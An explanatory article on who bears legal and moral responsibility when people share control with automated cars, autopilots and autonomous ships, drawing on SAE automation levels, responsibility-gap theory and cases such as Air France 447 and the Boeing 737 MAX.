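# Who is responsible when a person hands part of the control to an autonomous system

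## What is handed over and what the person keeps

A partial release of authority describes an arrangement in which a system may perform part of a task while a person keeps some legal duties for it. Examples include a driver switching on automated steering and a manager letting software screen job applicants. Much of the law that applies to these people is older than the systems. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, notes that transport law generally assumes a driver, pilot or captain; the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". A person can therefore have a driver's duties while doing very little driving, which becomes a problem when the person cannot in practice carry out all of those duties.

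In one example, a car is travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway with its automated system switched on when it comes up behind a lorry stopped in its lane. The lorry is visible from 150 metres, which the car covers in about five seconds. The system does not brake, and the collision injures the lorry driver.

Suppose the car has driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to watch the road throughout. The driver can still use the wheel and pedals, and had five seconds to do so if they were watching. They owe other road users the ordinary duty of care, and the injured man will probably claim against them or their insurer. If they were looking at a phone, they may also be prosecuted.

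Under conditional automation, the system does all the driving on motorways, and the person behind the wheel may look away from the road as long as they take over when asked. They can act once they receive a request, but the system will not send one if it has failed to detect a stationary lorry ahead. The law is also less settled here. On Chesterman's account, even if the driver still owes a duty of care, the standard drops as the manufacturer assumes responsibility for controlling the car. Yet Germany's 2017 amendments to its Road Traffic Act require the driver to stay mentally alert and to take over in "obvious circumstances" as well as when prompted, and a lawyer could argue that a stationary lorry counts as one.

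In the third version the person is only a passenger, with nothing to watch for and perhaps no pedals to press. One would expect the claim to go to the company that built or runs the car, and civil law can mostly achieve this through product liability and compulsory insurance. But when Chesterman surveyed criminal law, most of the jurisdictions that had opened their roads to autonomous vehicles still assumed a human driver with ongoing responsibility, which could make a blameless passenger answerable for the machine's mistake. Some statutes now give the person in the seat an immunity to prevent this.

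### The SAE driving levels

In 2014 the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a standards body, published a scale that sorts these arrangements into six numbered levels, and it has revised the scale since. The table follows Chesterman's description of the 2018 edition.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the driving | Drives |
| 1 | Helps with one function, such as holding a set speed | Drives, hands on the wheel |
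| 2 | Steers, accelerates and brakes | Watches the road throughout, ready to resume at any time |
| 3 | Drives and monitors the surroundings under set conditions | May look away, but must respond to a request to take over |
| 4 | As Level 3, and brings the car to a stop if nobody takes over | Need not respond |
| 5 | Drives without any human input | Nothing |

The three versions of the crash sit at Level 2, Level 3, and Level 4 or 5. (The SAE's own name for Level 2 is "partial automation", and it reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1, but in common use driver assistance covers Level 2 as well.)

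An autonomy level describes how a design divides the work of driving, but legislatures can assign liability to whomever they choose. In 2019, Georgia placed the burden for a driverless car on the person who "causes" it to move, while Texas placed it on the owner. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) reports that the English and Scottish Law Commissions concluded that autonomy levels are legally meaningless, since a vehicle is either autonomous or it is not and different laws apply in the two cases.

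The border between Levels 2 and 3 also troubles engineers, because a system there can drive well enough for people to stop watching and still need them to watch. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes an "unsafe valley" at this border and gives Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, as an example of a design right in it. Several manufacturers had announced that they would skip Level 3, though Mercedes obtained approval for a Level 3 system in December 2021.

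### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Saying that a driver is "in charge" conflates several things. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes four of them. Its definitions come from the design practice of engineers working on highly automated cars, not from law.

*Authority* is what an actor may do. The designer usually fixes it in advance, and it has two layers, the authority to control and the authority to change who controls. In one example, the driver may hand control to the machine or take it back, while the machine may only propose a shift. Engineers also speak of a component's "authorised power", which *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* defines as the range of actions it may take without referring to a superior.

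*Ability* is the means or skill to perceive a situation, select an adequate action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time and tools, so an excellent driver with half a second left to act does not have it.

*Control* means actually influencing a situation so that it develops as the controller prefers. It usually requires a loop of perception, choice and action. A driver who looks away breaks this loop, even with both hands on the wheel.

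People assign responsibility in advance to motivate certain conduct, and they refer back to it afterwards when they call someone to account.

When lawyers and philosophers ask whether a person "had control", they often mean ability in this vocabulary, that is, whether the person could have changed the outcome. A clearer name for this is practical control, which requires information, time, skill and a working means of intervening.

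The four can be split between different parties, even in ordinary settings. A co-pilot who is flying has control, but the captain can take over at any time and is usually responsible too if a less experienced colleague causes an accident. A rider on a loose rein leaves the movement to the horse but keeps most of the responsibility. The breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves in a way that people don't accept from horses, which is similar to the test for a defective machine under product liability.

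Flemisch and colleagues then propose an ordering. Ability should be no smaller than authority, and authority no smaller than responsibility:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for the parts of the control task that they have the authority and ability to perform. A driver responsible for braking, for example, should be permitted to brake and able to brake in time. Having extra ability does not break this rule, but it tends to lead to more authority and responsibility. People who rate their own ability highly want authority to match, and having both can create a responsibility, such as the responsibility to help a person in danger. The rule is a norm for designers, based on fairness and prudence. Courts do not have to follow it, and arrangements for sharing control break it in different ways.

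A person's authority exceeds their ability when they may intervene but cannot do so usefully. HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, deliberately designed its system this way. In an emergency that left no time for human reactions, the car took over completely, yet the driver kept the right to override it. The designers recognised the inconsistency but accepted it because liability and regulatory law required that a driver could always override. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case in which a manager has final authority over hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. They argue that formal authority over the final decision does not equip anyone to act on their responsibility.

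*Behind Human Error*, a book about accidents in hospitals, power stations and similar workplaces, uses the term "responsibility-authority double bind" for situations in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they see as necessary. At one nuclear plant, after the Three Mile Island accident, managers told staff to follow every written procedure to the letter, but the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. When a procedure was inadequate, technicians were in the wrong whether they followed it or departed from it. As licensed professionals, they also risked personal fines. They coped through a covert system of work that one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

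Software can create the same bind without changing anyone's formal authority. Suppose an expert system diagnoses a fault and presents its solution as advice. The operator looks wrong in hindsight if they reject good advice, accept bad advice, or correctly distrust the machine but fail to find the answer alone. *Behind Human Error* attributes this bind to the machine's control of the diagnosis, which gives it effective authority while the human remains responsible for the result.

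A person's responsibility can also exceed their ability while their authority is intact. For Flemisch and colleagues, the extreme case is an automation that does the whole control task while the human keeps all the responsibility. Driver assistance is a milder case, at least after a long uneventful hour, when the driver lacks the attention and time to react. More authority would not help, because the driver was always free to brake. Someone has to restore the missing attention and time or reduce the driver's responsibility.

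### Role, causal and legal responsibility

Responsibility needs splitting further. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word in 1968, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that debates about AI rarely reflect this complexity. Three of Hart's senses do most of the work when a person shares a task with a machine. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, causal responsibility is a person's actual contribution to an outcome, and legal responsibility is exposure to damages, punishment or sanctions. (The fourth, capacity-responsibility, concerns whether someone has the mental faculties to be answerable at all.)

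A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how far the role of intervening, the causes of harm and legal liability can diverge. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to intervene, but police concluded that Vasquez had most likely been watching a video. The car was in theory a Level 2 vehicle, and Vasquez seems to have treated it as Level 3. The software and Uber's choices also contributed to the crash. According to Chesterman, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving, and the system was not designed to alert the safety driver. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, who later sued the city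 and the state for negligence.

Legal responsibility takes at least three forms. Civil liability is mostly about compensation, and the injured party brings the claim. Criminal liability is about blame and punishment, and the state usually prosecutes. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) stresses that criminal liability requires a much higher standard of fault, so not everyone who is at fault for a death has committed a crime. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018)解释 the difference in terms of control, in that a fairly simple causal connection can often be enough in tort law, whereas criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Regulatory liability means answering to a public authority, which can impose a fine or withdraw a licence. It applies in addition to the other forms, so a regulator's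 approval of a product does not protect anyone from a claim in tort.

The driver in the motorway crash could thus owe damages without having committed an offence. This affects what counts as a fair arrangement, because a payment by the driver's insurer can compensate the victim without implying that the driver behaved badly, whereas a conviction does imply this.

### Why the duty stays behind

A driver can hand over the task of steering by pressing a button, but keeps the duty of care unless the law transfers it, because the driver owes that duty to other road users, who have not agreed to the handover. A contract between the driver and the manufacturer can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it does not by itself take away the victim's claim.

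Many of a driver's duties do not involve steering. Drivers may have to keep the vehicle roadworthy, be fit to drive, carry insurance, report accidents and see that children wear seat belts. In a 1970 British case that Chesterman cites, a lorry's brakes had failed, and this was a defence only if reasonable care would not have discovered the defect. The duty was to check the brakes beforehand, since a driver can do little once they have failed. Automation leaves such duties in place and may add to them, for example by making it careless not to install a software update.

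Delegation to other people works similarly. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer who sends an employee out to drive can be liable for the employee's negligence even when the employer is not at fault. But the employee is also a person who owes duties and whom the victim can sue, whereas a car cannot pay damages in any ordinary sense. Any responsibility the driver gives up must therefore pass to another person or company if anyone is to answer for it.

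### The responsibility gap and the mismatch

Sometimes nobody may be responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it sets out how the device will behave. People who burn down their houses while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Machines that keep learning after they are sold complicate this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The operator did nothing to cause this. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters and that nobody could have predicted the result. If responsibility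 requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice among actions, then nobody is responsible for the delay, which is what Matthias calls a *responsibility gap*.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might still be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, which weakens the argument. The maker would then be responsible for the sale rather than for a particular half-hour, but that may satisfy a claimant. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the inference more broadly, arguing that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that there are gaps but deny that they began with learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies have long spread decisions among so many people that each has a legitimate excuse.

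Researchers have described several responsibility gaps. Matthias described a gap in culpability. There is a gap in moral accountability when, for example, a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because software produced it. Public agencies may likewise be unable to explain their decisions to citizens, and engineers may never realize that preventing harm is part of their job. Burton and colleagues add a liability gap, in which the victim is left to bear the loss. These gaps can occur separately. For example, a compulsory insurance scheme could compensate every victim of a crash for which nobody deserves blame.

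A mismatch differs from a gap, though people often discuss both under one name because both start from a lack of control. In a mismatch, somebody does answer for the harm, but that person lacked practical control. The double bind produces mismatches, and so does a driver-assistance system whose driver has stopped paying attention. Madeleine Elish calls the human operator in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The quickest way to close a gap is to name a human who will answer for the harm, but this creates a mismatch if that person cannot change the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding such a person responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Matthias considered whether to close the gap this way for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, by having an expert verify each result. He called this the "trivial solution" and rejected it because the program was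 meant for places that had no expert.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to define when it is justified to name a human as responsible. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it expressed the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. The principle won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from philosophical work on free will.

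The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A system meets this condition if it would have behaved differently had those reasons or facts been different. One classifier sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies with great success, but it was responding to snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A car that drives on at the same speed whether or not a lorry blocks the lane also fails the condition. The reasons can be those of designers or legislators as well as the driver's, so a car that will not exceed the speed limit may be under meaningful human control even when its owner is in a hurry.

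The tracing condition requires that someone involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral role in its effects. The idea is familiar from drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to react is still responsible for a crash because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. A person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on" is in the loop but controls very little, so their presence alone does not satisfy the condition.

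Critics find the concept ill-defined, and people who accept the tracking condition can still disagree about whose reasons count. The tracing condition requires only one person with the right understanding, who may be an engineer who has never seen the road in question. A system could therefore meet both conditions and leave no responsibility gap, while a driver who could do nothing remained legally to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the two conditions into requirements for designers, and guard against this problem by including a separate requirement on the ordering of ability, authority and responsibility.

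Tracing helps establish when a person had a duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of collision avoidance systems in modern airliners. The default policy is for pilots to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, although they can override it. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that the cockpit will let the pilot do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a collision they later could not prevent. But the check depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work the pilot has to trust, and if the fault lies in that work, responsibility traces back to them.

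## Pilots and the rule of final authority

Aircraft have flown partly under automatic control since 1913, when Lawrence Sperry's autopilot, a gyroscope that moved the control surfaces through a motor and cables, first flew successfully. On a modern airliner, automatic equipment controls the flight for far longer than the pilots do. Yet lawmakers have barely changed the pilot's legal position, and one named person is still responsible for the whole flight, however much of it is automated.

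In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in the same part of the regulations as far as the emergency demands, but must report the deviation afterwards if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. A parallel rule for airlines puts the captain in command of the aircraft and crew and makes the captain responsible for the safety of everyone and everything on board (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). AOPA, an American pilots' association, compares this power to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

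The rule keeps the pilot's responsibility from exceeding their authority, as Flemisch and colleagues recommend, because the pilot who answers for the flight may also decide everything about it. It does not ensure that the pilot can use that authority. Aircraft design regulations are supposed to ensure that. In a small aircraft, for example, the pilot must be able to disengage the autopilot quickly or overpower it by hand. FAA guidance from 2011 also sets the delay that a design must tolerate between the pilot recognising a malfunction and starting to correct it. The delay is three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during manoeuvres and on approach. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, knew of no study that supported either number.

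### The autopilot in court

Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang, then at the New York research institute Data & Society, studied how courts assigned responsibility when autopilots became standard in the 1950s. They found that it mostly stayed with pilots and airlines rather than moving to the designers, even as the machines did more of the flying.

Two cases concern pilots who left the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed while landing in the turbulent wake of a large jet. The claimant blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court held that the pilot had caused the crash by misusing the instruments and not engaging the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, controllers redirected a pilot around bad weather, and the pilot flew into cloud by hand, entered a spiral and crashed. The court again found against the pilot.

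Manufacturers have usually escaped liability. After an airliner flew into a mountain, the claimants in *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) argued that the crew had unknowingly switched off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer, Bendix, had warned of accidental operation in the equipment manual, and the court treated the warning as a kind of guard. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that claimants very rarely win against autopilot makers, who fight every case and occasionally settle without admitting fault. In one exception, *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeal court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's manufacturer because the evidence showed that the autopilot had been on and had malfunctioned when it should have disengaged.

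Elish and Hwang conclude that the pilot, and through the pilot usually the airline, is responsible for the flight in nearly every case, whether the pilot uses the autopilot, leaves it off, uses it wrongly, or acts wrongly because it supplied false information. They call the operator a "liability sponge". The term overstates how firmly the cases support this conclusion, and Elish and Hwang themselves describe the early ones as mixed. The pilots in *Klein* and the 1981 case lost because they declined the machine's help, so neither was held liable for a machine's mistake. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), where an autopilot did malfunction and a sudden manoeuvre injured a passenger, the defendant was the airline. A California appeal court reversed a verdict in the airline's favour because the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable.

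The difficulty of proving a defect may explain as much of the pattern as the rule of final authority does. A pilot's responsibility comes with the position, but a claimant who sues the manufacturer has to prove a defect, and a crash tends to destroy the parts that would show it. Malfunctions have also become harder to reconstruct because electronic components have replaced mechanical ones. Elish and Hwang think a claim against a manufacturer is likely to succeed when there is physical evidence.

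Accident investigators have also tended to hold pilots responsible. When both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off in 1934, the American authorities named pilot error as the probable cause because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. They also reported that the fuel gauge had not worked adequately and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without establishing how much fuel it used. Sixty years later, in a study of accidents between 1978 and 1990, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) still attributed most of them to the crew, but acknowledged that such accidents typically also involved other people, the equipment and the environment.

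### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) generalized from this history. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the system. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and sets legal liability aside. But she expects press coverage and official reports to carry those perceptions into formal findings. People who believe an accident was their fault may also never use their legal rights.

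Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, so the backup water could not get through, and no indicator in the control room showed this. A relief valve that had opened to release pressure had also jammed open, and cooling water was draining out through it.

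The operators faced many alarms at once and had no direct reading of the water level in the core. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water in the system, so they shut off the remaining pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that investigators blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission described problems throughout the organisation, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have stayed minor without the human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to ending the account with them. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and workers had been following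 instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners. The control room's designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

Elish's explanation of how blame protects the technology depends on certification. Regulators approve an autopilot as a self-contained component that works under set conditions and hands back control outside them. If it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, it counts as having worked correctly, whatever happens next. Nobody certifies the pilot and autopilot together, although together they fly the aircraft. When an accident arises from the way they interact, the pilot is therefore the only part that can officially have malfunctioned. The automation's record is unaffected, and the accident counts as further evidence that people are the weak point. The industry and the press had introduced the technology in similar terms. In 1986 a newspaper quoted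 an expert who promised that the new Airbus A320 would protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

Elish grants that highly automated aircraft have made flying significantly safer. She also gives a case in which operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Because of a software error, it indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians delivered another. Their patients' pain was the only sign they had that something was wrong. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones form soon after a highly publicised accident, especially when the operators could see that something was wrong. She adds that the Therac-25 failed to work as designed,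 whereas the systems at Three Mile Island did work as designed. That contrast is strained, since a jammed valve was part of the Three Mile Island accident, but her points about early publicity and what the operators could see fit the crash she discusses next.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, which has computers between the pilots' controls and the control surfaces. In their normal mode, the computers override any input that would make the aircraft stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. If the computers lack reliable data, they switch to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection.

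The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed in 2011. At about two in the morning, universal time, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the measurements no longer agreed. The automatic engine control also disconnected, and the computers changed to alternate law. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

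The co-pilot who was flying announced that he had the controls. He made large movements to steady the wings and pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other co-pilot called out that they had lost the speed readings, which were wrong on the left-hand display for only 29 seconds. He saw that they were climbing and asked the flying co-pilot several times to descend. The flying co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

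The stall warning sounded at 2:10:51 and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot at the controls selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and started to fall. When the captain returned, a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was descending at roughly 10,000 feet a minute, with the wings meeting the air at more than 40 degrees.

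The warning had by then stopped, for a reason the crew had little chance of working out. The system discarded its measurement of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, and without that measurement it gave no warning. Keeping the nose up, which was the wrong action, therefore silenced the warning. When the pilot did lower the nose, as he should have, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

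On this record, the crew had both authority and working controls, and the engines and control surfaces responded to their inputs throughout. But they did not understand what was happening, and the BEA judged that they probably never realised they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed data. Neither co-pilot had high-altitude training in handling unreliable airspeed or flying by hand, and no cockpit message clearly indicated that the speeds disagreed. Even with these allowances, some pilot error remains. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators thought shock could explain the pilot's first pull on the stick, but not why the pilot persisted with it.

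In its final report of July 2012, the BEA looked beyond the crew's actions to the industry's safety model, which assumed that pilots confronted with a failure would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the problem, then find the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 lost control of the flight path at the start, so they could not diagnose the problem or find the right procedure. The BEA also wrote that warning design and pilot training did not reliably produce the behaviour this model required.

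Elish shows that American news outlets led with the pilots. A 2012 CNN report concentrated on the crew's loss of control and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing and was already replacing the probes. But *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), from the German broadcaster DW, opened with faulty sensors and inadequate training as the causes. The crash is therefore weaker evidence of a general press habit of leading with the pilots than Elish's examples suggest. It better supports her point about certification, because the accident happened after the autopilot had disconnected as designed.

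### The judgment of 2026

The pilots were dead, and the criminal case was against Airbus and Air France. According to the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, a decision in May 2021 sent it to trial, and the trial court acquitted the companies in April 2023. It had found acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the deaths, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the court of appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

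The court set out six faults in a summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues*.

| Company | Fault | What the missing step would have done, in the court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Provided no general message in the cockpit explaining the origin of the failure | Enabled the crew to react correctly from the first seconds |
| Airbus | Did not introduce its stall recovery procedure before the accident | Enabled the crew to react correctly while the aircraft was still recoverable, at 35,000 feet |
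| Airbus | Kept the failure in the severity class "major" instead of "hazardous" | Allowed the European regulator to order new procedures and training, and made it possible to ground the aircraft |
| Airbus | Was slow to pass what it knew to the airlines | Brought forward the airlines' decisions on training |
| Air France | Gave crews no adequate training for this situation | Prepared them to respond to it |
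| Air France | Made too little of its own crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009 | Given pilots the information they needed to cope |

All six concern information or training, so the judgment is about how the two companies prepared people to take over from the automation. The severity class is included because a higher one would have led to both. The court did not fault the autopilot for disconnecting, and its summary contains no finding against the flight computers or the stall warning that stopped. The finding closest to the design of the aircraft concerned the missing message in the cockpit.

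Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident and so broke the chain of causation between the company and the deaths. The court replied that the faults it had found ruled this out from the start, and that the case file did not support the argument. Its summary doesn't explain further, but most of the reasoning can be inferred from how it worded the individual faults. An intervening act breaks a causal chain if it is independent of earlier events. If better information and training would have enabled the crew to react correctly, their failure to do so resulted partly from the companies' negligence. The court accordingly described each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the situation that led to the deaths. The trial judges had also found negligence, but the two courts disagreed about whether it had certainly contributed to that situation.

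The court of appeal went further and called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). This makes sense as a statement about criminal liability, since nobody else was on trial, but it is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account of the causes, in which the pilot's inputs put the aircraft into the stall. The French pilots' union, a civil party to the case, concluded more modestly in SNPL's *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that nobody can reduce the crash to an isolated human error. The president of the victims' association said the judgment had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

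Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. This is a few minutes of revenue for either of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), so the penalty is mostly to their reputations. Both deny criminal liability and have announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus (2026) objects that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' request for an acquittal at the first trial. At the appeal, however, prosecutors asked for a conviction. Air France notes that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability. Its representative told the court that the company had the means to train crews at high altitude but did not do so "because we sincerely believed it was unnecessary", according to France 24's *French court finds Air France,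 Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The convictions are not final, and a lawyer for the families did not rule out another full trial if the Court of Cassation finds fault with the judgment.

The outcome is a partial counterexample to Elish's theory. The court held the organisations behind the cockpit legally responsible and explicitly ruled that the operators' errors did not excuse them. But this took seventeen years, and the public had formed its view of the pilots long before. The BEA's report was not meant to settle who was responsible, since under European law its safety recommendations create no presumption of blame or liability.

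### The Boeing 737 MAX

On flight 447 the automation disconnected and left the crew with an aircraft they did not understand, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX, software acted without a command from the crew. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual or include it in their training.

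On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, which caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. He had final authority over the flight and could have cut power to the stabiliser with two switches, but nobody had told him MCAS existed.

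Boeing had assumed that this would not matter, because the effect would resemble a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which pilots already had a procedure. Its safety assessment supposed that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2020, investigators for the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing had also tested pilots' reactions without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Airbus had made a similar assumption. Its "major" rating for a loss of airspeed data depended on the crew diagnosing the failure quickly, and the BEA found that flight 447 did not bear this out. In both cases the manufacturer rated a failure as tolerable because it counted on a human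 response that it had not adequately established. (Makers of automated cars face the same problem when they decide how long a driver needs to take back control.)

Telling the pilots about MCAS did not fully solve the problem, because they could still be left without a working way to intervene in time. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA informed airlines about the risk and directed crews to the existing procedure. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of sensor failure occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser as instructed, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn it back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

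In this case, people outside the cockpit easily meet the tracing condition from the debate on meaningful human control, because people at Boeing knew what the software could do. In January 2021, the company admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### What the rule achieves

Defenders of final authority can reply that the rule has a different purpose, which is to ensure that an aircraft in trouble has one person who decides and that everyone on board knows who it is. Flight 447 supports this argument. The captain left for his rest without giving specific instructions for the storm zone ahead, and it was only implicit which co-pilot was to stand in for him. A minute and a half into the emergency, the co-pilot who had recognised the climb took over the controls without announcing it, and the other took them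 back almost at once, also unannounced. Clearer command could well have helped, since the co-pilot who had recognised the climb was calling for corrections that the BEA judged imprecise but sufficient in the short term.

The rule also saves time, because a pilot who may depart from any regulation in an emergency does not have to ask permission while the aircraft loses height. This helps only if the pilot knows what to do. The Lion Air captain could have cut the power to the stabiliser without permission, but he did not know what was moving it.

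A further argument is that people pay more attention when they cannot pass the blame to someone else. This is plausible for a driver tempted to look at a phone, and prosecutors of drivers rely on it. It is less convincing for airline pilots, who usually die in the crashes they fail to prevent and hardly need the threat of a lawsuit as well. Inattention was not the problem in these accidents either. The co-pilots of flight 447 noticed the loss of airspeed within seconds, and the Lion Air captain fought the stabiliser for minutes. Fear of liability could have made a difference at Airbus, Air France and Boeing, where people had months to decide on training, manuals and warnings. If courts put the blame on pilots because they have final authority, these companies have less incentive to make those decisions carefully.

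Section 91.3's grant of final authority to the captain is therefore easier to defend than its assignment of responsibility. There is a strong case for giving the captain the last word during the flight, and it does not depend on making the captain the main person to blame afterwards. Lawyers can separate authority from blame, and to some extent they already do. American courts hold manufacturers liable for proven defects, and the Paris court convicted two companies without reducing the captain's authority.

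Shipping regulators have tried to require that the person with final authority also be able to intervene. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships under which the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Morgan's *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (2026) says that naming a master in a document is not enough, because that person must genuinely be able to intervene. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* adds that the crew, on board or remote, should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it. This is harder for a master ashore when the ship's own systems determine its actions, a case the code also covers. The code sets goals but leaves the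 technical means open. It has applied voluntarily since 1 July 2026, and the IMO plans to use the experience gained to draft a binding version for 2032.

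## Laws that move driving duties to the manufacturer

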